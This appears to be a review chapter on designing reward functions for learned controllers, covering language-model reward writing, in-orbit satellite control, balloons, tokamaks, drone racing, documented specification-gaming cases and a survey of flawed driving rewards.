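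The designer must still set a weight on style. The passive-walking study weights style at 0.1 and the task at 0.9. When the Cosmo team raised the style coefficient from 0.4 to 0.9, the discriminator scored the motion as more human-like, but the score for safe foot contact fell from 0.72 to 0.68. Each of these contact scores has a spread of about 0.11, so the drop is only weak evidence of a trade-off.

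Newer methods replace the discriminator with a generative model of human motion that stays fixed while the policy trains. *FMP* (2026) uses such a model to turn the robot's recent motion into a nearby human-like reference, then rewards the robot for tracking it. A designer can inspect this reference, or apply it only to the arms, which is hard to do with a discriminator's single number.

### Language models that write rewards

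Rewards in simulators are usually short programs, so language models can write them. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this in a loop. A language model reads the task description and writes several candidate rewards. The system trains a policy on each and keeps the best reward. It then gives the language model training statistics, such as how each reward term changed, and asks for improved versions. For example, a term that stays near zero throughout training probably needs a larger weight or a wider kernel.

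In 2024, DrEureka extended the method to real robots. It prompted the language model to write rewards that also encouraged safe behaviour, and used the model to choose the ranges for domain randomisation. One resulting policy kept a real four-legged robot balanced on a yoga ball.

Statistics can't always show how a policy succeeds. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking up to a package and pushing it to a goal while keeping contact. Under Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package. Their system, the Reward Design Agent, divides the instruction into subtasks and gives videos of each trained policy to a vision-language model, GPT-5, which scores every subtask, describes what went wrong and revises the reward.

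In one round, the robot moved the package by leaning on it with its torso. In response to the weak hand contact, GPT-5 multiplied the reward for forward progress by the smaller of the two hands' contact values, so pushing with the torso or one hand earned no progress reward. In an early round, the policies delivered the package every time, but their alignment score, which rates how well they followed the instruction, was only 0.30. It rose to 0.68 over later rounds.

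The table compares the methods on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and 4 humanoid tasks. Both automated systems used the same language model and received the same amount of training.

| Reward | Arm: alignment | Arm: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | at most 0.25 | at most 0.08 |

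The agent tried 20 rewards per run on an arm task and 40 on a humanoid task, with a full round of training for each reward. The human-written rewards came with the benchmarks, so the last row doesn't show what an expert could achieve with the same number of attempts.

Video analysis accounted for most of the improvement. On two of the tasks, adding it to a slightly improved Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Dividing the instruction into subtasks then raised success to 1.00 but hardly changed alignment. The agent did badly when subtasks conflicted. In a basketball task, for example, the rewards for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it.

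### Who decides what counts as success

A loop of this kind needs a score for choosing between rewards, and that score becomes the real objective. People supplied the score in the search by Jaswal and colleagues, which wrote the three-kernel reward for the robot arm. The arm succeeds if its average error is below 2 cm. In another task, a four-legged robot succeeds if it stays up for 500 steps under repeated sideways pushes and its average displacement stays below 10 cm. An arm that shakes violently but keeps its average error at 1.9 cm would pass, and the score would not favor a smoother one.

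Choosing the best of many candidates also favours lucky ones. Jaswal and colleagues trained each of 30 candidates per task three times, so they retrained the winner ten more times before reporting its success rate. The four-legged robot succeeded 48% of the time, about as often as the arm. The language model chose the policy's observations as well as its reward. When it could change only the observations, the arm's success rate was zero.

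The Reward Design Agent keeps the reward whose policy gets the highest subtask scores from GPT-5, rather than choosing with a hand-written success test. The alignment figures in the table come from GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, which also rated videos against the instruction. The agent therefore optimised something very close to the measure on which it beat Eureka, while Eureka did not. On the benchmarks' own success tests, which don't depend on a language model, the agent did slightly better than Eureka on the arm tasks and worse on the humanoid ones.

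The alignment gain may still be real, since throwing a package plainly violates an instruction to push it. But the two models may make the same mistakes, as the reward models in the drawer experiment did when both scored the wrong drawer about as highly as the right one. Ratings from people who watch the same videos would be a better test of the gain.

The humanoid benchmark had no text descriptions of its tasks, so Lee and colleagues also wrote the instructions, including the requirement to keep contact with the package. If they had required only that the package reach the goal, throwing it would have satisfied the instruction, and GPT-5 would have had little basis for rejecting the throw.

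## Rewards behind controllers that ran on real machines

A controller on a real machine has to cope with faulty sensors and sticking actuators, and it has to follow the operators' safety rules. Its reward must account for all of this unless something outside the reward does. Teams rarely publish which of these problems they handled in the reward and which they handled elsewhere. One of the fullest accounts is about a small satellite, whose team published both its first reward and the revision.

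The University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin built InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite that reached orbit in January 2025. It turns with three reaction wheels, small flywheels at right angles to each other. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. On 30 October 2025, a learned controller turned InnoCube to a commanded attitude, or orientation. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. Once a second, a small network takes the satellite's last two states and its own last command as input and sets the torque of each wheel. The team trained the network entirely in simulation with a variant of PPO, varying the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15%.

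### The satellite's reward, term by term

The reward measures the attitude error as e = 1 − |q₀|, where q₀ is the cosine of half the angle θ that the satellite still has to turn. For small angles, e is about θ²/8, with θ in radians. The error is 1 at 180° and 0.000038 at 1°.

The revised reward consists of a main term minus four penalties. The main term has four cases, where ω is the satellite's rotation rate (taken here in degrees per second):

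- if e is below 0.000038, so the satellite is within about 1° of the target: 1 + 1/(ω + 0.1) + 1/(100,000e + 0.1)
- otherwise, if the error has shrunk since the last step: exp(−e/0.14)
- if the error has grown by an amount Δ, but by less than in the step before: 0.1·exp(−Δ/0.14) − 1
- in all other cases: exp(−e/0.14) − 2

At zero error and zero rate, the first case gives 1 + 10 + 10 = 21, and the penalties are all zero if the command is also steady. Outside the 1° band, the exponential is below 1 and the last two cases are negative, so the satellite's reward per step never exceeds 1.

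Because e grows with the square of the angle, exp(−e/0.14) is close to a Gaussian tracking kernel with a width of 61°. This kernel guides the satellite from far away, but its value is nearly the same at 10° and 2°. Inside the band, the last fraction is a second, much narrower kernel that falls to half its height at 0.16°. The table gives the main term for a satellite that is closing in very slowly.

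| Remaining angle | Main term |
|---|---|
| 90° | 0.12 |
| 10° | 0.97 |
| just outside 1° | 1.0 |
| just inside 1° | 11.3 |
| 0.5° | 12.0 |
| 0.1° | 18.2 |
| 0° | 21 |

The second case has a loophole. Moving closer earns the same reward however short the step, so a satellite just outside the band could creep inwards for ten steps, swing out in one, and repeat. Each round would earn almost 9 before penalties, much as the bicycle earned reward by circling. However, the large bonus makes reaching the target more rewarding. With the team's discount factor of 0.95, creeping forever earns at most 20 in total, while holding the target perfectly earns 420. Even a satellite that takes 50 seconds to arrive, with no reward on the way, earns 32.

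### Retraining for a new speed limit

The first version of the reward had the same four cases without the narrow kernel, so its maximum was 11. It subtracted ω itself and set no limit on how fast the satellite could turn. After the launch, but before the first test, the operators imposed a limit of 20°/s about each axis. The controller might exceed this when the target was far away, and the satellite would then switch it off at once. The team flew it anyway on 30 October, and it settled within 1° of the target on every axis in 114 seconds. They then trained it further under the new limits, with these penalties:

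- 0.1e for the remaining attitude error
- 0.5ω² for rotation
- 5·(|ωₖ| − 10)² for each axis k that turns faster than 10°/s
- 50‖a − a′‖², where a and a′ are the current and previous wheel commands, each between −1 and 1

The operators recommended the soft threshold of 10°/s to leave a margin below the hard limit. Turning at 12°/s about one axis adds a penalty of 20, which nearly cancels the best possible reward. At 20°/s the penalty is 500.

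Djebko and colleagues added the last penalty, a smoothness term, to prevent reward hacking through bang-bang commands, which jump from one extreme to the other. Under the flight limits, one second of full torque changes the rotation rate about a heavy axis by only 0.8°/s. A policy that reverses a wheel every second therefore keeps the satellite nearly still and incurs less than 0.1 per step in rate penalties. The smoothness term adds a penalty of 200 for each full reversal. The team does not report a policy that behaved this way, so the term may have been a precaution. The finished controller still gave more aggressive commands than the satellite's conventional one, and the team suggests increasing the smoothness weight if that becomes a problem.

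### Results in orbit

On 17 December 2025 the retrained controller turned the satellite by 120° six times. The satellite took 44 to 96 seconds to settle, compared with 36 to 38 seconds in simulation. Six turns from more varied attitudes two days earlier took 52 to 124 seconds. The team counted the satellite as settled once all three axes had stayed within 1° for 15 seconds. After that, the average error on any axis was at most 0.21° and the largest momentary error was 0.91°.

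Faults in the wheels explain at least part of the delay. Each wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after being switched on, and a wheel sometimes did not respond near standstill. In one turn on 8 December, a wheel failed to respond twice and settling took 132 seconds. Neither the simulator nor the reward included these faults. The controller recovered because it kept correcting the remaining error.

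The satellite has no star tracker, and for these tests it estimated its attitude by integrating gyroscope readings. The errors therefore measure how closely the controller matched the satellite's own estimate, and they would not reveal a slow drift in the gyroscopes.

InnoCube's default controller is a conventional one that computes torques from the attitude error and the rotation rate. In the same two programmes, it settled within 1° in three turns out of seven and two out of six. It settled every time only when the team relaxed the tolerance to 1.8° and 2.0° respectively. The mission's strictest requirement was 17°, for reflecting laser light back to a ground station, so the engineers tuned the default controller by hand with no emphasis on high performance, and they did not retune it after launch. The learned controller, however, was trained with a bonus for getting within 1°, the same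 threshold used in the test. Djebko and colleagues therefore present the default controller as a "contextual reference". A fair comparison of the two methods would need a conventional controller tuned for 1°.

### The Safety Cage

InnoCube enforces its hard limits with a separate program, the Safety Cage, which runs alongside the controller and checks the satellite's telemetry against rules that operators set from the ground. If the satellite turns faster than 20°/s about any axis, or a wheel exceeds its speed limit, the Safety Cage disables the controller and stops sending commands to the actuators. An operator must then reset the system. The software also clips wheel acceleration to 100 rpm per second, and no experiment may last longer than 15 minutes.

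The wheel limits are 1,500 rpm for the two heavy axes and 700 rpm for the light one. If everything starts at rest, a wheel at its limit turns the satellite around a heavy axis at about 12°/s, but around the light axis at about 24°/s. The wheel limits alone would thus protect the heavy axes, but the light axis also needs the rule on rotation rate.

Switching off is safe here because InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides and gains power even while tumbling. A drone has no comparable safe state. The Cage never intervened during the experiments, so the flights did not test how well it works.

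### Balloons that hold a position

Learned controllers had run on demanding machines before InnoCube. In 2020, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, trained one for Loon, a Google project that supplied internet access from balloons. A balloon of this kind can only change altitude, and it steers by finding winds that blow the right way. The task was to stay within 50 km of a ground station. Schuler, Kiselev and colleagues (2025), in *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the distance reward as

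r = 1 if d < 50 km, and c·2^(−(d − 50 km)/τ) otherwise,

where d is the distance from the station. The factor c creates a sudden drop at the edge, and τ is the distance over which the remaining reward halves. With c = 0.4 and τ = 100 km, for example, a balloon would earn 0.4 just outside the circle and 0.2 at 150 km. The first part of the formula simply counts time inside the circle, which is also how the team scored its flights. The second part guides a balloon that has drifted away.

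Over flights lasting days or weeks above the Pacific, the balloons spent about 55% of the time within 50 km of their target. They could not have reached 100%, because some winds make it impossible to stay in range. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) later described an open simulator for the same task. It came with a controller that had trained for more than a month in Loon's own simulator, according to *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

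Saunders, Saeedi and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Optimal Launch Sites of High-Altitude Latex-Balloons using Bayesian Optimisation*, trained simulated balloons with equal reward everywhere inside the target circle. Some learned to fly along its edge, where a small error in the wind forecast carries them out. Adding a reward term that increases towards the centre kept the balloons inside for longer on average in weather they had not trained on.

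Schuler and colleagues made a similar change for solar-heated balloons, also in simulation, and got their best results by doubling the reward within 25 km. The printed formula for another of their variants sets the reward inside the circle equal to the distance from the centre, which would favour the edge. That variant performed about as well as Loon's reward, so the formula is probably a misprint.

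### Shaping plasma in a tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained networks to control TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, by setting the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. The targets included the plasma's current, position and outline, and many of them changed during the experiment.

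The reward converts each error into a quality between 0 and 1, using two numbers that the designer picks, "good" and "bad". With s = (error − good)/(bad − good), one version of the quality is 2/(1 + 19ˢ), capped at 1. It is 1 at the good value and 0.1 at the bad one. The qualities x₁, x₂, … then combine into one reward,

Σ wᵢxᵢe^(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢe^(αxᵢ),

where wᵢ are weights and α is negative. This leans towards the worst quality. For two equally weighted qualities of 0.9 and 0.3, the plain average is 0.6, but with α = −5 the reward is 0.33. The plasma therefore cannot make up for a bad outline with a very accurate current. Ending the simulation early, for instance by exceeding a coil's current limit, brings a large negative reward.

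In the first full experiment, the typical error was 0.62 kA in the plasma's current and 0.75 cm in its outline, where the aim was to stay within 5 kA and 2 cm. Other policies held plasmas of unusual shapes, including two separate droplets for 200 milliseconds. One reward specified only position and current. Leaving out the shape helped, because the policy then produced a rounder plasma, which is naturally more stable.

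Degrave and colleagues added one reward term because of a hardware fault. When a coil's current changes direction and the requested voltage is too low, the power supply can get stuck at zero. The term lowered the reward for currents near zero, and the policy learned to apply more voltage when crossing zero. The reward did not cover forming the plasma, which a conventional controller did before handing over to the policy. The team also advises a simpler fallback controller or an interlock on any machine that cannot tolerate a sudden loss of plasma, because training does not guarantee that the policy will avoid one.

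In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) adjusted the reward to make the control more accurate. The original reward for the plasma's outline had a good value of 5 mm and a bad value of 5 cm, so reducing the error below 5 mm earned nothing extra. They changed these values to 0 and 2.5 cm, which lowered the score for a 5 mm error from 1 to 0.71. In simulation, the average outline error over five training runs fell by 65%. They also tested each reward in one experiment on the real machine.

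| Reward for the outline | Error in simulation | Error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm |
| Narrower values | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm |

The policy trained with the narrower reward performed better in simulation but worse on the machine. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the more precise policy tolerated this less well. Two experiments are too few to be sure, but a stricter reward may help little once most of the error comes from the simulator.

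Results were better for the "snowflake", a shape with two X-points, where magnetic field lines cross. Training with the strict reward from the start mostly failed in simulation because, as with any narrow kernel, a misplaced X-point earned almost nothing. Training with the original reward first and then the strict one reduced the X-point error by 57%, compared with 19% for more training with the original reward alone. On TCV, the two-stage policy tracked the X-points with an error of 1.74 cm, compared with 3.66 cm in the 2022 experiment. The plasma then began to oscillate vertically and collapsed 0.58 seconds after the handover.

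Tracey and colleagues fixed a lasting error in the plasma current without changing the reward. They added the average error so far to the policy's observations, which lets the policy correct a constant offset.

### Racing against champions

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, built Swift, a drone that raced three human champions using only its onboard sensors. Its reward at each step is

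λ₁(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) + λ₂exp(λ₃δ⁴) + λ₄aω + λ₅‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖² − crash,

where d is the distance to the next gate, δ is the angle between the camera's axis and that gate, a is the command and aω is its rotation part. The crash term is 5 for hitting a gate or the ground and also ends the episode. The first term is gate progress, which did better than tracking a time-optimal trajectory in Song and colleagues' comparison.

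The reward includes a camera term because Swift estimates its own position more accurately when it can see the next gate. With λ₃ negative, the fourth power makes this term very flat at small angles. At half the angle where it drops to 37% of its maximum, it is still at 94%, compared with 78% for a Gaussian. The drone therefore loses little reward by looking slightly away from the gate. In the races, it turned towards the next gate later than the human pilots did.

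Swift won 15 of 25 races and recorded the fastest time, half a second faster than the best human time. Four of its ten losses came from colliding with the opponent and four from hitting a gate. The reward has no term for an opponent, and Swift could not detect one. It flew to minimize its expected time whether it was ahead or behind, while the human pilots could slow down to protect a lead.

The reward alone did not close the gap between simulation and reality, so Kaufmann and colleagues recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, used the data to model the errors in the simulated sensors and aerodynamics, and trained the policy further with those errors included. In simulated tests with realistic errors, three other methods could not finish a lap without such data.

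In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human champions to win a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports a best time of 16.56 seconds for two laps of an 11-gate track. The organisers' results list no finishing times for the three humans in their heats against the Delft drone, or for either drone in the final, so reliability mattered as well as speed.

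Bahnam and colleagues list the reward weights for all six networks they flew. Five have a weight of 1 on gate progress, but the fastest has a weight of 0. The fastest started from the second-fastest network, which had trained with the progress reward, so it did not have to learn to fly from scratch. Only these two networks have a penalty on changes in the motor commands, and they have the largest weights on keeping the gates in view. The team also changed the randomisation and the starting positions, so readers cannot tell from the list which change made the drone faster.

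The drone crashed twice in seven flights with the second-fastest network because hard turns pushed the accelerometer beyond its range. The team fixed this by having the position-estimation software use predicted accelerations whenever the sensor reached its limit. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, the team's drone flew into another team's drone, which it could not detect.

### Common terms and unpublished attempts

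Several terms in these rewards have little to do with the task. Swift's camera term helps it estimate its position, the tokamak's penalty on small currents avoids a power-supply fault, and the satellite's soft threshold helps keep it within an operating limit. The satellite's revised reward, Swift's reward and those of the two fastest Delft networks also penalize changes in commands. A designer working only from the task description would probably leave out all of these terms.

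The controllers for the satellite, the snowflake plasma and the fastest Delft drone were also trained in stages, each starting from a policy that had learned under a different, usually more forgiving, reward. Only Tracey and colleagues tested training without the first stage. Their result suggests that a reward copied from a paper may fail if the policy starts from scratch, even if it worked well for the original team.

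It is harder to establish why each reward was changed. Saunders and colleagues saw balloons exploit the flat reward and then changed it. The satellite's rate penalties came after its operators introduced a new rule, while the tokamak's reward was narrowed for greater accuracy. The Delft team did not change the reward after the drone's sensor crashes.

Rewards that fail in simulation rarely reach a machine, and most papers report only the version that flew. A successful flight therefore does not show how many rewards the team tried or whether a simpler one would have worked. Djebko and colleagues published two versions, but changed the penalties, the bonus and the simulated limits at the same time. They did not fly a controller trained without the smoothness term, so the telemetry cannot show whether that term was necessary.

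## Recorded failures and surveys of published reward functions

Most accounts of discarded rewards have passed between colleagues by word of mouth, but two collections have put some in writing. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 cases from evolutionary computation, in which a program randomly varies candidate designs or controllers and keeps those with the highest scores. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) gathered 26 first-hand cases from across machine learning, 16 of them new.

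Many of these cases come from games and text generation. In those involving physical systems, the fault was in the reward itself, the measurements used to compute it, or the simulator.

### Wrong rewards

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a toy brick and stack it on another. One version of the reward measured the height of the brick's underside. If the bricks are equally tall, the underside is one brick-height above the table both when the brick is correctly stacked and when it is lying upside down on the table. The arm learned to flip the brick, which is much easier than stacking it. Measuring the height of the brick's centre would have distinguished the two outcomes, since the centre is three times as high when the brick is stacked as when it is flipped.

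The flipped brick did no damage, but a similar omission could have broken a fusion machine. Dharna and colleagues quote an interview with Martin Riedmiller, a leader of the tokamak project by Degrave and colleagues, about an early policy that held the plasma stable for two seconds. It did so partly by using coils that the engineers had installed for a different purpose. This put heavy mechanical strain on the machine, and the physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again. A human engineer would have avoided those coils without being told. The team fixed the problem without changing the reward, by removing the coils from the policy's available actions and retraining it.

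Rules about when an episode ends can also hide a gap in the reward. Batra and colleagues (2024) searched for many different ways for a simulated humanoid to move forward, classified by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The standard version of this task ends the episode if the humanoid's torso drops below a certain height. When they removed that rule, the humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. The reward for moving forward had never required walking, and only the height rule had kept the humanoid upright. This was a discovery for the team because they wanted unusual gaits, but the same reward would have been wrong for a designer who wanted a walking robot.

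### Wrong measurements

Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object without writing a reward function. A person repeatedly watched two short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal, and the training program inferred a reward from these choices. The person knew the goal but saw the scene from only one viewpoint and could not judge depth. As a result, the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it seemed to be holding the object. According to Dharna and colleagues, the team solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to estimate.

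Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary program to connect transistors on a reconfigurable circuit board, aiming to produce a steady 25 kHz signal. The score rewarded any output at all, a frequency close to 25 kHz, and steadiness over a 2-millisecond sample, which is only 50 cycles. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The tracks on the board were acting as an antenna, and the circuit was amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a high score. A longer sample would probably have revealed the fluctuations, but the reward was also flawed because it gave credit for amplified noise.

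### Wrong simulators

When an aircraft lands on a carrier, its hook catches a cable that slows it down. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control a simulated version of this system by setting the braking pressure on two drums attached to the cable. To score well, the software had to keep mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot low. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

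Lehman and colleagues describe how the evolved software braked so hard that the force became too large for the simulator to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero. In a 16-bit whole number, for example, adding 1 to the largest value, 65,535, gives 0. Zero force counted as no stress, so the most violent landings received perfect scores. The scoring rule was sensible and would have given the same software a terrible score if the simulator had calculated the force correctly.

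Numerical errors can also add energy to a simulation. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures, using a simple method to calculate their motion at each time step. The method was accurate enough for ordinary movements but accumulated errors during very fast ones, so some creatures reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts.

A test on real hardware would have revealed the fault in Feldt's software, but not the one in the reward for the flipped brick. Checking with an independent instrument, such as a second camera or an oscilloscope, reveals a wrong measurement. Neither check would have revealed the strain on the tokamak if nobody had thought to measure it.

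### What the stories leave out

Neither collection can provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many rewards the same researchers wrote without incident. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 cases from 90 submissions. Dharna and colleagues publicly asked for stories of AI surprising its creators, especially in ways that might seem unsafe. Such a request attracts dramatic failures and misses dull ones, like a drone that tracks its route slightly worse than it could.

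Most of the stories also lack a control, a second run that differs only in the suspected cause. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Dennis and colleagues (2020) in which a program changed the joint resistance of a simulated robot while two policies learned to move it. The program earned reward for widening the gap between the policies' scores. It seemed to apply stronger forces to one policy and make the task easier for the other, but the researchers never fully established how it distinguished them. The program may have detected that the two policies moved the robot into different positions. A run in which both policies visited the same positions would have tested this.

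A successful repair gives some evidence of what caused a failure. If the hand starts grasping properly once judges can see depth, poor depth perception was probably the cause. Accounts given years later can lose details, though. Lehman and colleagues call Feldt's error a floating-point overflow in a heading, but standard floating-point numbers overflow to infinity, not to zero. The exact mechanism is therefore unclear, although the lesson about the simulator does not depend on it.

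### Eight checks on driving rewards

A survey of published rewards can measure how common faults are because the number of rewards examined is known. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars, almost all in simulation. They included every such paper they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from specialist venues. They studied ten of these in detail, usually writing to the papers' authors for missing information, and applied eight checks to the rewards. Failing any of the first five checks indicates a fault, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

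| What the check looks for | Papers that failed |
|---|---|
| Terms that reward a way of driving instead of its outcome, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 had such terms |
| A ranking of two trips that contradicts what people agree on | 7 of 9 |
| More tolerance of risk than people accept | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes that a trained policy has found | 1 mild case |
| Missing outcomes, such as passenger comfort | 10 of 10 |
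| Outcomes that the reward counts twice | No count given |
| Tuning by trial and error | 8 of 8 |
| An incomplete description of the reward, discount factor, time step or end of the episode | 9 of 10 |

The denominators differ because not every paper gave enough information for every check. Some checks also depend on judgement. Knox and colleagues call their list of necessary outcomes highly subjective and count two further papers as arguable cases of the first fault.

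Many controllers in this field would fail the first check, because a tracking penalty always rewards a particular way of doing a task. One surveyed paper shows how this can cause harm. Jaritz and colleagues (2018) trained a car in a racing game with the reward v(cos α − d), where v is the car's speed along the road, α the angle between its heading and the road, and d its distance from the middle. With d in metres, a car half a metre off centre earns only as much as a centred car at half the speed. They noticed that the car therefore stayed near the middle instead of taking the best line through bends. The racing drone that tracked a fixed trajectory had a similar problem.

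But sometimes the goal is to move in a particular way. A satellite pointing at a ground station needs a small attitude error, and an aerobatic helicopter has to fly the right shape. In such cases a tracking penalty measures success directly. The terms in the 13 papers therefore could have distorted the driving, but Knox and colleagues did not find that they did so in all 13.

### Is a crash better than staying parked?

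For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They assumed that everyone would prefer the parked car. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return to the car that crashes.

Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) gave their car a reward equal to its speed in m/s at each tenth of a second, for speeds up to 5 m/s, and subtracted 10 for a collision. Driving at 5 m/s offsets the collision penalty in about 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues estimate a return of 601.5 for a trip that ends in a crash, −50 for staying parked until time runs out, and 1,225 for a successful trip.

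A crash ends the episode, so the car loses about 620 that it could have earned on the rest of the route. These numbers therefore don't imply that a trained car would crash on purpose. But the loss shrinks as the car nears its destination. In the last few metres, a crash lowers the total reward by little more than the penalty of 10, although it would injure people just as badly as a crash halfway along the route. A policy that nearly always crashes also still earns more reward than one that stays parked.

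### How many crashes a reward tolerates

Even a reward that ranks the parked car above the crash can tolerate far too many crashes. To find out how many, let S be the return for a successful trip, I the return for staying parked and C the return for a trip that ends in a crash halfway. A car that completes N trips for each crash earns NS + C in total, while a car that stays parked on all N + 1 occasions earns (N + 1)I. The two are equal when

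N = (I − C)/(S − I).

If each route has length L, the car covers (N + ½)L between crashes at this point. Any car that crashes less often than that earns more by driving than by staying parked.

Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated car to cross intersections. The reward was −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume a 20-metre route that takes four seconds, with a time limit of 20 seconds. A successful crossing then takes 20 steps and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Waiting for the whole 20 seconds returns −1, and crashing after two seconds returns −10.1. Trying to cross therefore has the same expected return as waiting when the car completes 9.1/1.8, or about 5, crossings per crash, which is about 110 metres of driving per crash.

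The time limit affects this result as much as the penalty does. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds at intersections where the view was blocked. Waiting out that limit returns −3, and with everything else unchanged, the tolerated distance falls to about 50 metres per crash. Knox and colleagues leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers trained with it. Applying a discount factor of 0.99 at every step of the 20-second version gives about 140 metres, so leaving it out has little effect on this result.

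The strictest of the nine rewards, by Cai and colleagues (2019), subtracts 1,000·(v² + 0.5) for a collision at v m/s. It tolerates one crash per 1.02 km. (Knox and colleagues print a return of −515.71 for the crash, but their final result matches the formula, which gives about −2,342.)

Knox and colleagues compare these figures with police-reported crashes in the United States. Cai and colleagues' reward would still favour driving if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. This comparison implies that the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per crash. Knox and colleagues assume that drinking multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober driver of the same age would drive about 75,000 km per crash.

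The comparison is rough because a short stretch of road at an intersection is more dangerous than an average stretch, but this difference in danger is unlikely to explain a gap of several thousand times. Also, one of the nine rewards comes from the racing game, where crashes injure no one.

To match the sober teenager, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 6.7 million instead of 10. An untrained car would then learn to stay still, and the penalty could also ruin the critic's predictions, as large velocity penalties did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Knox and colleagues accept that designers have a reason to use a smaller penalty early in training. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. Several of the legged robots described earlier learned with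 penalties that grew in this way.

Knox and colleagues' survey covers only driving, though they suspect that similar flaws are common elsewhere. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a recent survey of robotics, Liang and colleagues classify 114 methods, most of which use large pretrained networks to judge a robot's behaviour. They treat rewards written by hand for a single task mainly as the earlier approach, so their survey has no direct counterpart to the failure rates from driving. A count for aircraft or satellites would need its own sample.

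### Trial and error

All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards described much the same process. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained a policy, looked at the result, and adjusted the weights or terms, repeating this until the policy was satisfactory. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experienced users of reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

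Knox and colleagues object that the reward is supposed to define the problem, so designers should not adjust it to suit one solution method. In practice, a reward that works well after an hour of training with one algorithm may work badly after a day, or with another algorithm. If researchers then use it to compare algorithms, the one they tuned it for has an unfair advantage.

They do accept trial and error in two situations. Designers may use it for shaping terms kept separate from the true reward. And if a policy's behaviour makes designers realise that they want something different, they should change the true reward to match. The InnoCube team's new rate penalties are an example of the second situation, because the operators had introduced a new speed limit.

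### A reward that suits only one learner

Booth and colleagues tested how strongly the best reward depends on the learning method. They used a tiny simulated grid, with food in one corner and water in another, so that they could train many thousands of agents. At each step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. Its true score is the number of steps in a 200-step episode on which it is not hungry.

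A reward in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues trained ten agents with each of 5,196 such rewards, using a simple algorithm called Q-learning. They ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores, changed one training setting, and ranked them again. Identical rankings would have a correlation of 1 and unrelated ones a correlation of 0.

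| What changed | Rewards compared | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, PPO to DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that the two rankings agree on which of two randomly chosen rewards is better about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

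The discount factor is a doubtful test of this idea because it is part of the objective. But the rankings still hardly agreed across learning rates, which set the size of each update and are not part of the objective. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since rewards with similar scores can swap places between two sets of ten runs.

The largest differences were real, however. Booth and colleagues ran 1,000 more tests of a reward that gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Averaged over all of training, the agent was free of hunger for about 47 steps per episode with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 6 with 0.99.

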